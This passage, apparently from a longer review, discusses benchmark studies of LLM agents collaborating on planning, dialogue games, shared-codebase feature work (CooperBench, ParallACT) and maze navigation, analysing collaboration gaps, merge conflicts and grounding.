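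### Teams that sometimes beat a lone agent

A lone agent doesn't always do better than a team. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, gave teams 180 planning tasks. In some, two agents chose a menu, each knowing part of the ingredient stock and the guests' preferences. In others, a leader and two workers divided up jobs under limits on private and shared resources. A plan's score was its value as a percentage of the best possible value, or zero if it broke a limit. The researchers tested seven models, comparing teams of agents that all used the same model and could talk for up to six rounds with a lone agent that received all the information and had to decide at once.

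Scores depended heavily on how the agents received their information. With preferences given as numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 as a team and 96.7 alone. With partial descriptions in ordinary language, it scored 56.0 as a team and 90.7 alone. Smaller models could fail even with numbers. GPT-4.1 mini dropped from 95 alone to 12 as a team, a true collaboration gap. Qwen3-32B scored 11 alone and 5 as a team, so it mostly lacked the skill to do the task even by itself.

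When dividing up jobs, GPT-4.1 mini did better as a team, by 50 to 41, and with a calculator and a solver its lead grew to 68 against 45. To find out why, Wang and colleagues added teams in which every agent had all the information but could still discuss the plan. These are the scores without the tools:

| Model | Lone agent, all information | Team, all information | Team, divided information |
|---|---|---|---|
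| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

Discussion helped every model when all the agents had the full facts, and dividing the facts hurt every model. For GLM-4.7, the two effects were about 20 points each and cancelled out, so the usual comparison of a lone agent with a team would have shown no gap. The lone agent could not review its plan, unlike the lone agents in the maze study, which could review their route. If it had been allowed to revise its answer, it might well have done better, which would have made the collaboration gap larger.

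### Where the studies agree and clash

In HiddenBench, Sanzaru and the planning tasks, as in the mazes, models that could do a job with all the facts often failed when several agents had to pool them. GPTNT found almost no gap between lone agents and identical pairs, but its lone agents failed three times out of four, which left little room for pairs to do worse. The gap is easiest to see on tasks that a model can nearly always do alone.

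The studies seem to disagree about whether longer conversations help. The most direct test is *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026). In one of its five games, two players each see a position from the same chess game and must decide which position came first. In another, one player describes a photo so that the other can pick it out of six. Each player could write 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) in total, and the researchers divided the conversation into 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. A pair with 16 turns could split up the two messages it would have sent in a 2-turn conversation, so extra turns shouldn't lower the score.

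In the chess game and a game of questions about two pictures, most models gained little or nothing from the extra turns. In the two picture-matching games, all five models got worse, mainly because the pairs stopped early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on the photos, and each of those turns allowed only about 11 words. Pairs given more turns therefore talked less, so this result doesn't show that talking more is harmful. Scores rose with more turns in a game where players look for the one person who appears in both of their lists. But models mostly guessed one person per turn, and at 16 turns a program that guessed at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

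Eisenstein and colleagues use the two-turn conversation as their baseline, and their main results don't include a lone player with both halves of the information. The test therefore measures what back-and-forth adds, but not the size of the collaboration gap. In an earlier study, people did a similar photo task with 12 wrong photos to rule out, and got 86–91% right using about 60 tokens per conversation. They spoke aloud and had no word limit, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a short exchange can be enough.

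Other results on longer conversations are mixed. In COMMA, the AI pairs stopped improving after four or five turns, while human solvers kept improving. In HiddenBench, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 11% after five rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the drop comes from only three tasks and is small enough to be due to chance.

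This is consistent with the gains from discussion in the planning tasks, where each round gave a partner a complete plan that it could check against the numbers to catch mistakes. In HiddenBench, another round helps only if an agent uses it to mention a fact that nobody has asked about.

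## Experiments with two agents adding features to the same code

Two agents in a maze build one route together and must agree on every move. Programmers more often write their pieces separately and find out later whether the pieces fit. CooperBench, by Khatua and colleagues, has 652 tasks that test whether agents can work this way. The researchers paired each of five models from 2025 with a copy of itself, and the best pairs completed just over a quarter of the tasks.

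### Where the tasks come from

The tasks use 12 open-source libraries, nine in Python and one each in TypeScript, Go and Rust. Python accounts for 560 of the 652 tasks. For each library, the researchers picked one to four changes that human contributors had submitted and rewrote each as a feature description. They then invented other features that a team might want at the same point in the library's history. Each real feature and the invented ones around it form a pool. The 34 pools have two to 12 features each, and every pair of features in a pool makes one task. A pool of *n* features gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tasks, so six features give 15.

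The 652 tasks use only 199 features, so each feature appears in six or seven tasks on average. If a model can't write a certain feature, it will fail every task that includes it. The results are therefore less certain than they would be with 652 unrelated tasks.

The features are small. The reference solutions change 52 lines on average, usually in one or two files. A model that rates programming tasks estimated that half the features would take a person 15 minutes to an hour, and 43% would take one to four hours.

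Two features can contradict each other, and then no amount of coordination would let two agents add both. To rule this out, the researchers wrote a version of the program for each pool that included all of the pool's features, and checked that it passed every feature's tests. This doesn't prove that two separately written patches can merge, but the agents may divide the work however they like, so one can always write both features while the other submits no changes.

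The researchers also wrote a separate reference solution for each feature. In 77.3% of the tasks (about 504), the two reference solutions cause a merge conflict. In the remaining tasks (roughly 148), Git can merge them automatically, so a pair of agents may well pass without coordinating.

### One task from assignment to verdict

Jinja is a Python library for filling templates, such as web pages, with data. Its `groupby` function sorts a list into groups, for example users by city. In one task, the first agent had to add a `case_sensitive` setting, off by default, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The second agent had to add a `reverse` setting, which lists the groups in descending order.

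Each agent received a description of its own feature, a plan for writing it and a private copy of the code to edit and run. Neither could see the tests. Each could take up to 100 actions, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message. The agents worked at the same time, and a message appeared in the partner's prompt at the partner's next step. The agents were told that their two copies would be merged at the end. They were also told to prevent merge conflicts by agreeing on exact files and line numbers, and to send a final message about what they had done.

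Both settings belong in the same list at the top of the function, so both agents needed to edit the same spot. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words in total. The first agent claimed lines 1161 to 1230, and the second agreed to wait. The first then told the second to put `reverse` directly after `case_sensitive`. In its own copy, the first agent added `case_sensitive` with the correct default. The second added both settings to its copy to avoid a merge conflict, but in its status message it gave the default for `case_sensitive` as `True`. Neither agent noticed the mismatch, and the task failed. Leaving out some details of Python notation, the list should have ended like this:

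```
default=None,
case_sensitive=False,
reverse=False,
```

Khatua and colleagues attribute the failure to the default value. The agents had agreed on where to edit but never discussed what value to write, and a single message stating the value would have been enough to prevent it.

When both agents have finished, a program makes up to three attempts to merge their patches. It starts with an ordinary Git merge. If the result doesn't pass the tests, the program tries a union merge, which keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict. If that fails too, a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrites the conflicting lines. The two agents succeed together if any of the three merges passes the tests.

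The small model is meant to resolve trivial conflicts, such as when two agents indent the same code differently. The researchers chose a tiny model so that it wouldn't repair faulty programs. It sees only the conflicting block and five lines on either side. They trained it on conflicts between feature patches and on variations generated by GPT-4o, using GPT-5's resolutions as the correct answers. It makes little difference to the scores. For pairs of GPT-5 agents, it raised joint success from 26.6% to 27.9%.

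The union merge matters much more, as `groupby` shows. If each agent had added only its own setting, Git would have reported a conflict, because both had inserted a line in the same place. A union merge would have kept both lines, giving the list above. But if one copy has `case_sensitive=False` and the other has `case_sensitive=True`, a union merge lists the setting twice, which is a syntax error in Python. By adding its partner's line to avoid a conflict, the second agent may have turned a harmless conflict into one that stops the code from running.

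### Scores alone and in pairs

The percentages below come from the number of tasks out of 652 that each model completed.

| Model | Alone | Identical pair | Gap in percentage points | Share of solo baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 | 27% |

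The paper's summaries of these results differ. In the introduction, Khatua and colleagues put joint success for GPT-5 and Claude at 25%, about half the solo figure, a rounding that makes the agents look slightly worse than they were. The abstract of an earlier version gives an average drop of 30%, but the counts show an average drop of 15 percentage points, or 43% of the solo baseline. The latest version's abstract gives "at least 30%", which is consistent with the 43% relative drop.

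Models that did better alone didn't reliably do better in pairs. MiniMax-M2 completed 95 more tasks than Qwen3-Coder when each worked alone, but only four more in pairs.

All five models date from 2025. The project behind the benchmark, CooperBench (2026), measured a gap in May 2026 of only about five points for the newer GPT-5.5, which passed 56% of tasks alone and 51% in pairs. But those pairs could fetch each other's code from a shared Git repository as well as send messages. On a subset of 50 tasks, CooperBench (2026) found that pairs of GPT-5.5 that could only exchange messages passed 27%, about half the 51% that a lone agent passed.

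Part of the original gap could come from splitting the work rather than from poor collaboration. A lone agent can run the program with both features in it and fix whatever breaks, but paired agents never see the merged program because the merge happens after both have stopped. In the maze experiments, Davidson and colleagues could separate these effects by giving a lone agent both split maps. The closest equivalent here would be a lone agent that reads both assignments but writes each feature in a separate copy of the code, without seeing the two combined. Khatua and colleagues didn't report such a condition in January.

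In the version they presented at COLM in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. They report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten, so splitting the work needn't lower the success rate much. They also found that pairs of the best models failed about half of the tasks where each agent could write its own feature by itself.

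The second result is better evidence than the raw gap because it leaves out features that were too hard for the agents. It doesn't rule out ordinary coding errors, since an agent that can write a feature may not get it right every time. If each agent succeeded 85% of the time, both would succeed only 72% of the time (0.85²), even with perfect coordination. But coding errors alone wouldn't explain a failure rate of about 50% unless each agent succeeded much less often than that.

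### Easy, middling and hard tasks

Khatua and colleagues found that the gap was widest on tasks of middling difficulty. They define the difficulty of a task by how many of the five models failed it alone:

difficulty = 1 − (number of models that solved the task alone) / 5

They then rescale the scores so that the easiest tasks get 0 and the hardest get 1. They suggest that agents have plenty of effort left for coordination on easy tasks, but can't manage both coding and coordination on harder ones.

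The gap between pairs and lone agents is small on the hardest tasks because these are defined as the tasks no model solved alone, so pairs can't do worse. The result on easy tasks is more informative. Lone agents did well on them, which left pairs plenty of room to fall behind, but pairs fell behind less than they did on tasks of middling difficulty. One possible explanation is that easy tasks leave agents more effort for coordinating. Another is that easy features need fewer edits to the code both agents have to change, which would make them easier to merge as well as easier to write.

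By contrast, several models solved most of the easy mazes alone but almost none in pairs. Paired agents have to exchange information to make progress in a maze, while two agents who ignore each other can still finish some coding tasks. CooperBench therefore tests communication less strictly than its low scores suggest, at least on the easiest tasks.

### Three and four agents

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks from three pools, Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents from two to four. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. They take this as evidence that coordination gets harder as a team grows.

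However, larger teams may also have had more features to add. The paper doesn't specify whether each extra agent brought an extra feature, but the software that Khatua and colleagues published suggests that it did, because it defines this kind of team as "N peer agents, each assigned one feature". If so, a team of four would have to get four features right, and would fail more often than a pair even if coordination were no harder.

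To estimate this effect, suppose that each agent's part works with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the team succeeds only if every part works. With two agents,

*p*² = 0.686, so *p* ≈ 0.83

Three agents would then succeed 57% of the time (*p*³) and four agents 47% of the time (*p*⁴). At the other extreme, suppose every agent writes its own feature perfectly and the only failures are clashes between two agents' patches. Two agents form one pair, which avoids a clash 68.6% of the time. Three agents form three pairs and four agents form six, so they would succeed 32% (0.686³) and 10% (0.686⁶) of the time.

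| Number of agents | Measured | Predicted if only separate coding errors matter | Predicted if only clashes between pairs matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% |

The measured results lie between the two predictions, as expected if both coding errors and clashes caused failures. Success fell by almost 39 percentage points between two agents and four. Needing two more features to work would explain about 21 or 22 of those points, and the larger team could account for the remaining 17 or so.

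The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. With 46 tasks, each measured rate has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, and the prediction for four agents is based on the rate for two, which is just as uncertain. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so they may be averages over the pools, or the number of tasks may have differed between team sizes. If the number differed, the larger teams may have had harder tasks.

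A much better comparison would be a lone agent adding three features and then four. If its success rate fell as steeply as the team's, the extra features would explain the drop. Khatua and colleagues report no such runs for these tasks. The tasks were also much easier than the benchmark as a whole, where pairs of agents passed no more than 28%, whichever model they used.

### With messages and without

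Khatua and colleagues also ran all 652 tasks with messaging switched off, so neither agent could find out what the other was doing. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, all except Qwen3-Coder, but made no significant difference to joint success. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected agents that could talk in plain English to coordinate more closely.

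The table shows how many tasks passed after an ordinary Git merge, and how many passed after the union merge and the small model were also tried. The appendix calls these figures "merge success", but they must be the shares of tasks that passed the tests. If they were the shares that merged without conflicts, the figure would be 100% once the union merge was tried, because a union merge leaves no conflicts.

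| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | All three attempts, no messages | All three attempts, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

For the two strongest models, messages did help when merge conflicts were left unrepaired. Pairs of GPT-5 agents passed 20.4% of the tasks with messages and 13.9% without. The union merge then fixed enough conflicts between agents working without messages to make the two pass rates equal. The messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the merge could fix anyway.

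The finding that messages don't help depends partly on how the evaluation merges code. The same messages would have been useful in a project where every conflict stops work until a person resolves it, though most tasks would still have been left unfinished. Even with an ordinary merge, MiniMax-M2 pairs passed slightly fewer tasks when they could talk, although they had fewer conflicts.

The instructions probably encouraged this pattern. They covered preventing conflicts and discussing line numbers, and the agents in the `groupby` task did both. The instructions didn't cover agreeing on names, default values or what the finished program should do. Khatua and colleagues say that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains. But the revisions they describe mostly dealt with overlapping edits, late coordination and missing status updates, so prompting agents to compare the meaning of their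 changes might work better.

The actions agents spend on talking don't seem to explain much of the pairs' failure. Some models spent as much as a fifth of their actions on communication, which left fewer for writing code. But raising the limit above 100 actions brought no improvement. The limit also applies to each agent, so a pair already had up to twice as many actions as a lone agent.

The silent pairs are a useful baseline because they show how well two agents do when neither knows anything about the other's feature. With GPT-5, these pairs had a success rate of 27.9%. Letting the agents talk freely did not raise that rate, while a single agent that knew both assignments reached 48%. When Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand, the most common cause they found was an agent working as if its partner's changes didn't exist, even though it had been told about them.

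## Experiments with coding agents that serve different people

The agents in CooperBench knew that they had a partner and that a program would merge their code. In a large code base, an agent may know neither of these things, because a different developer has assigned a second agent to the same files. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 tasks for this situation. Each task combines two requests that could have come from developers who don't know about each other.

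Agents' work often overlaps in real projects. Developers usually submit a patch as a pull request, which is a request to add it to the shared program. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 repositories and found that 79% were open at the same time as another pull request by an agent. They tried to merge one overlapping pair from each of several hundred repositories. Git reported a conflict in 20% of the pairs where both patches came from the same agent product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 42% of the pairs from different products. The data record the product but not the person, so we can't tell how many of these pairs came from developers working separately.

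Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found a similar rate of conflicts in *AgenticFlict*, where 28% of about 107,000 pull requests by agents conflicted with the main version of the program. They left out pull requests that projects had already merged, which probably raises the figure.

### Why a central planner can't simply take over

Most teams of agents work on a single person's request, which a planner can divide into parts that fit together. In ParallACT, the two requests arise separately, so somebody would have to collect them before a planner could divide the work. Mediratta and colleagues argue that this won't work for thousands of developers, because every request would have to wait for the planner, and if the planner broke down, everyone's work would stop.

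The argument is weaker for small groups. In one experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), four users each wanted a pull request fixed and merged before a release deadline, but there wasn't enough time to test all four. When each user had a separate agent, Claude Opus 5 teams merged 81% of the value of the best possible plan, and Claude Sonnet 5 teams merged 78%. A single agent serving all four users merged 92% with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5. The separate agents could comment on each other's pull requests, but they rarely merged the most valuable ones first. Teams reached 97% when everyone was given the priority order and an appointed lead agent was told to drop the last pull request. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order and no lead, so even here the agents didn't strictly need a planner.

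Longer queues are harder for a single agent to manage. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent a queue of about 32 pull requests on average and asked it to choose which to merge and in what order. Some combinations passed the public tests but broke the program in ways that only hidden checks revealed. The best of six models scored 66.6% for safely delivering the pull requests that affected one another, compared with 53.1% for the best simple rule that took them one at a time. Only 8 of 324 runs got a whole queue exactly right. Although that standard is strict, the result suggests that a single agent in charge of merging can't yet be relied on to catch every clash between patches written separately.

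### Complementary and contradictory requests

ParallACT has 70 complementary tasks and 85 contradictory ones. In a complementary task, the two parts must use the same interface, meaning the names and data formats that connect them. For example, one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes code that uses the result. If the function returns a list and the other code needs a dictionary (a set of labelled values), the patches merge cleanly but the program fails.

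In a contradictory task, both requests change the same code in ways that can't simply be combined. Suppose one developer wants a function to let users select fields, and another wants it to offer compact output. Each agent may put its new option in the same argument position, but a joint solution needs two separate arguments. "Contradictory" is a slightly misleading name, because one program can satisfy both developers even though the obvious ways of writing the two changes clash.

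One of the contradictory tasks comes from Ansible, a tool for managing computers. Its function `isidentifier` checks whether a piece of text is a valid name. The first request is to tighten the rules, for example by rejecting accented letters. The second is for an option to accept names with dots in them, such as `foo.bar`. These are the first lines the function needs, with notes on the rules in the rest of it:

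```
First request:   def isidentifier(ident):                      # new rules
Second request:  def isidentifier(ident, allow_dotted=False):  # old rules
Joint solution:  def isidentifier(ident, allow_dotted=False):  # new rules
```

When two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on this task without knowing about each other, one rewrote the rules and the other added the option to the old rules. Each patch passed its own tests, but no merge of the two passed both sets of tests. A single copy that was given both requests solved the task.

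### How the researchers checked the tasks

The first request in every task comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. Mediratta and colleagues wrote the second request themselves for 27 tasks, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write it for the other 128. They reviewed every task by hand and ran automatic checks.

For a contradictory task, the original program must fail both requests' tests, and a reference solution for each request must pass that request's tests. The two reference patches must fail the combined tests, both when applied one after the other and when merged with Git. A separately written joint solution must pass the combined tests, which proves that the task is solvable.

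Complementary tasks have a different check. The two reference patches must pass the integration test (a test of the two parts working together) after a simple merge, but neither may pass it alone. The tasks are hard because agents that haven't seen those patches may choose other names or formats.

The checks cover only the reference patches, so they can't guarantee that every pair of correct patches will clash in a contradictory task. The tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol seem to allow lucky merges more often than the handwritten ones. Pairs of Opus agents that didn't know about each other solved none of the 12 handwritten contradictory tasks they tried, but solved 21% of the 38 written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

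The researchers chose tasks in which separate work collides, so their failure rates don't measure how often this happens in practice. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) deliberately changed functions in Django, a Python library for building websites, while an agent wrote code that used the old versions. The combined code failed in 97% of runs, although each patch worked alone. When they instead gave agents 417 pairs of tasks from real Django pull requests, one run out of 834 had this problem. The real rate is probably higher, because human reviewers had already approved these changes and Xia and colleagues excluded pairs whose original patches caused merge conflicts.

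### Scores and costs

Mediratta and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. They ran three open-weight models on all 155 tasks, each in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table averages these six combinations of model and harness.

The figures in brackets show weighted token use, where 1.00 is the amount one agent uses to handle both requests. An output token counts five times as much as a new input token, and a token that the model has already processed counts a tenth as much as a new one.

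| Scenario | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) | 72% (1.00) |
| One agent after the other | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% (1.06) | 71% (0.96) |
| Two turns each | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) | 52% (1.95) | 70% (1.73) |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% (1.02) | 53% (1.05) |
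| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% (0.99) | 58% (1.04) |
| Free messages, shared file | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% (1.30) | 66% (1.18) |
| Planned check-ins, shared file | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% (1.52) | 64% (1.30) |
| Free messages, inboxes | 30% (1.61) | 69% (1.32) | 23% (1.34) | 61% (1.18) |
| Planned check-ins, inboxes | 32% (2.23) | 77% (1.39) | 28% (1.50) | 64% (1.26) |
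| Messages, partner's request given | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% (1.59) | 71% (1.24) |
| One agent, with the tests | 98% (0.74) | 100% (0.54) | 96% (0.61) | 97% (0.73) |
| Parallel and unaware, with own tests | 38% (0.77) | not run | 32% (0.69) | not run |

With so few tasks, the margins of error for Opus reach 14 points on contradictory tasks and 16 on complementary ones. The drop from one agent to two unaware agents is still statistically significant for both kinds.

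In another scenario, a planner agent received both requests but had to delegate the coding to two subagents. With Opus, this setup scored 58% and 77%, not significantly worse than one agent doing everything. A planner can therefore handle two requests well enough once somebody has collected them.

### One agent after the other

In the simplest alternative to a planner, the first agent finishes and the second starts from the changed program. With Opus, this raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54%, using almost the same number of tokens as working in parallel. For the open-weight models, a single hand-off did as well as one agent with both requests. The agents exchanged no messages and the second never saw the first one's request, so the code alone gave it most of what it needed.

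A second turn for each agent added a lot of cost and no clear benefit. Giving agents the history of earlier edits didn't help either, and for the open-weight models it lowered the average on contradictory tasks from 60% to 53%. Mediratta and colleagues had expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work. Instead, the next agent removed at least half of the lines just added in 30% of Opus hand-offs, up from 15% without the history. In the transcripts, agents often seemed to mistake those lines for a failed attempt at their own request and replace them.

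The instructions may have contributed to this. They told the second agent that another agent had worked on the program and that it should continue from there. They didn't tell it to keep the first agent's feature working, though that instruction seems easy to add.

Mediratta and colleagues reject hand-offs as a general solution because, with 100 agents, each might have to wait for 99 others. Token costs don't include this wait. But agents could start in parallel and take turns only at the end. If an agent's patch conflicted with one already merged, the agent could revise it, as human developers routinely do. ParallACT doesn't test this, because both agents have stopped by the time their patches are merged. The evaluation tries three automatic merges, the last with the small model from Khatua and colleagues, and counts a success if any merge passes. The 16% success rate therefore measures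 how often the first drafts fit together, and a project that sent conflicting patches back to the agents might do much better.

### Two agents at the same time

The test results show that the drop to 16% came from combining the patches, not from weaker coding. With Opus, the first agent's patch passed its own tests on 68% of the contradictory tasks, the second agent's on 92%, and at least one of them on 98%. Both patches therefore worked separately on 68 + 92 − 98 = 62% of the tasks, the same as the success rate of one agent with both requests.

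The contrast was even clearer when each agent had its own tests. Each patch passed alone 98% of the time, but the combined code passed only 38% of the time.

This isn't yet evidence that the agents are bad at collaborating. Two agents that don't know about each other can't coordinate, and the researchers chose tasks where separate solutions tend to conflict. The scenarios in which the agents can communicate are a better test of how well they work together.

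Telling the agents about each other without letting them talk made little difference. They still didn't know what their partners were changing. Opus rose from 16% to 26%, which could easily be chance, and the open-weight models stayed at 19%. On complementary tasks, the open-weight average rose by five points.

Mediratta and colleagues then let the agents communicate through a shared file or through separate inboxes. In some runs the agents could write whenever they liked, while in others they were told to share their plans before coding and to check in after each important change. The best version for Opus used inboxes and planned check-ins. It doubled success on contradictory tasks to 32%, but it also nearly doubled token use, so the number of tokens per solved task barely changed. That number was about seven times as high as for one agent with both requests, while a hand-off used about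 2.2 times as many tokens per solved task as that single agent.

On complementary tasks, messages helped more than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. The open-weight models went from 53% to 66% with free messages in a shared file, closing about two thirds of the gap to one agent's 72%. On contradictory tasks, their best result closed only about a fifth of the gap. This makes sense because agreeing on a name or a data format can be enough for a complementary task, but a contradictory one also requires an agent to write code that does both jobs. The paper's analysis of the messages also suggests that agents often read them too late.

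When each agent received the other's request word for word, Opus reached 56% on contradictory tasks, close to the 62% for one agent and 24 points above the best ordinary message scenario. Knowing the partner's request may not explain all of that improvement, because the instructions differed in two other ways. Only in this scenario were agents told that their patches would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards, and only here were they offered a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message. In the ordinary message scenarios, each agent was told to complete its own request, with no mention that the combined program mattered. Adding the same two things to those scenarios, without revealing the partner's request, would show how much of the improvement came from knowing the request.

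### What the newer models add

The open-weight models were Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. On the 50 contradictory tasks that every model tried, they averaged 72% when one agent had both requests, compared with 62% for Opus. Their unaware pairs scored between 16% and 28%. The gap between single agents and unaware pairs therefore appears with more than one company's models and more than one harness.

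Messages helped some combinations much more than others. On the same tasks, DeepSeek in Codex went from 28% to 50% with planned check-ins in a shared file, and GLM in Claude Code went from 20% to 48%. One agent with both requests scored 78% and 84%, respectively. Qwen in Claude Code barely improved, from 16% to 18%. On the 35 complementary tasks that every model tried, open-weight pairs with free messages in a shared file averaged 79%, compared with 78% for one agent. So a collaboration gap isn't inevitable, even when agents work in parallel and can't see each other's code.

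Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026), and has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In the merge-queue experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, which used Opus 5, separate agents still did worse than one agent serving everyone, though the tasks were about deciding which work to finish first.

ParallACT makes it much less likely that better coding would close most of the gap on tasks like these. With access to their own tests, agents running on 2026 models nearly always wrote both halves correctly, but the combined halves still failed on about two thirds of the contradictory tasks. The 2025 results from CooperBench had left that possibility open, because even the best lone agent failed about half the tasks.

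ParallACT can't show whether models have become better at collaborating since 2025, because nobody has run the older models on it. Comparing its scores with CooperBench's wouldn't show this either, because the tasks and instructions are too different. But results on both benchmarks suggest that seeing a partner's code helps. GPT-5.5 had only a small gap on CooperBench when paired agents could fetch each other's work, and a single hand-off closed most of the gap in ParallACT.

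## What the transcripts show about why agents fail to coordinate

A score can show that a pair of agents failed, but finding out why requires looking at what they wrote and did. Davidson and colleagues, Khatua and colleagues, and Mediratta and colleagues each read some transcripts from their own tests by hand and had language models label many more. A single transcript often makes a mistake easy to see, but it is harder to tell how common that mistake is or whether the pair would have succeeded without it.

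### Rows, columns and first messages

In one maze game, two copies of Grok 3 got their coordinates crossed. The start was at row 1, column 1, and the agents saw different things to the right of it and below it:

```
Agent A     Agent B
@.          @?
?           #
```

Agent A wrote each position as a row and then a column, but didn't say so, and Agent B assumed that the column came first. To A, (1,2) meant the open cell to the right of the start, while to B it meant the wall below it. The start and goal didn't reveal the mismatch because their positions, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order. The centre box in the Glasgow mazes could hide a mismatch in the same way. Agreeing on a notation would have fixed this mistake, but not A's other one, which was to tell B that the cells to the right of and below the start were both open, although A's own map hid the lower one.

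Some models do a lot to prevent such mix-ups in their first message. OpenAI's o3 typically opens by defining a coordinate system, giving its starting position, asking about the cells it can't see and suggesting a move. In one game it sent its whole map with the rows and columns numbered from 0 to 5, gave the positions of the start and the goal, and proposed moving down to (1,0). It then asked its partner to confirm that this cell was open and to describe the cells around it.

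GPT-4.1 mini can also solve these mazes alone, but its opening message is much less useful. It explains what the symbols on the map mean, which its partner already knows from the instructions. It doesn't propose a coordinate system or make its starting position clear. Davidson and colleagues noticed that many smaller models never share their maps. These models ask about cells as they go and often give moves as directions, such as "up" or "left". Directions need no coordinate system, but they make it harder to keep track of where the pair is.

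The opening message also affects how the partner writes. When GPT-4.1 mini opens, o3 partly copies its style. o3 still proposes a coordinate system, but it no longer tries to establish the whole map and mostly looks for the next good step. Copying can also help. When GPT-4.1 mini replied to the o3 message described above, it used o3's coordinates and went through the requested cells one by one, including one at (1,−1), which is outside the maze. Models also tend to adjust their message length to their partner's.

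The Glasgow players copied each other too, but they could move to a better scheme over several games. The agents have only one short game, so if they start with a poor format, they may well keep it until the end.

### Measuring grounding in the maze games

To check whether grounding mattered beyond a few striking examples, Davidson and colleagues took 50 games from each of 53 pairings of 13 models. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled what the agents did in each game. Each agent could earn one point for each of these:

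- establishing where the start and the goal were
- sharing its map
- trying to combine the two maps

The pair also got two points if it combined the maps at the outset, one if it did so gradually and none if it never did. The maximum is eight, so

grounding score = (points for agent A + points for agent B + points for timing) / 8

Suppose both agents establish the start and the goal and share their maps, but only one tries to combine them, and does so gradually. The pair gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, a grounding score of 0.75.

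Across the 53 pairings, the grounding score correlated at 0.69 with the weighted outcome, the maze score that gives partial credit, so differences in grounding could statistically account for about half of the variation between pairings (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Stronger models may both do more grounding and be better at mazes, which would produce a correlation even if grounding had no effect. After adjusting for model strength, model family, maze difficulty and a few other factors, Davidson and colleagues still found that a grounding score of 1 was associated with a weighted outcome 0.30 higher than a score of 0. For comparison, pairs of o3 agents scored 0.49 higher than pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents.

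Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while pairs that worked out the route step by step averaged 0.47. But planning ahead seemed to help only pairs that had done some grounding. The researchers' statistical model gives

gain from planning ahead = −0.04 + 0.28 × grounding score

With no grounding, the gain is −0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It rises to about 0.10 at a grounding score of 0.5 and 0.24 at a score of 1. This makes sense because an agent that plans a whole route from its own map has to guess what is in the hidden cells. With 30% walls, four hidden cells along a route would all be open only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

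These are correlations, and the labels behind them are imperfect. Agreement between labelling models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83 across the features, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only Gemini's labels, every link kept its direction and remained statistically significant but was weaker. For example, the average gain from planning ahead fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

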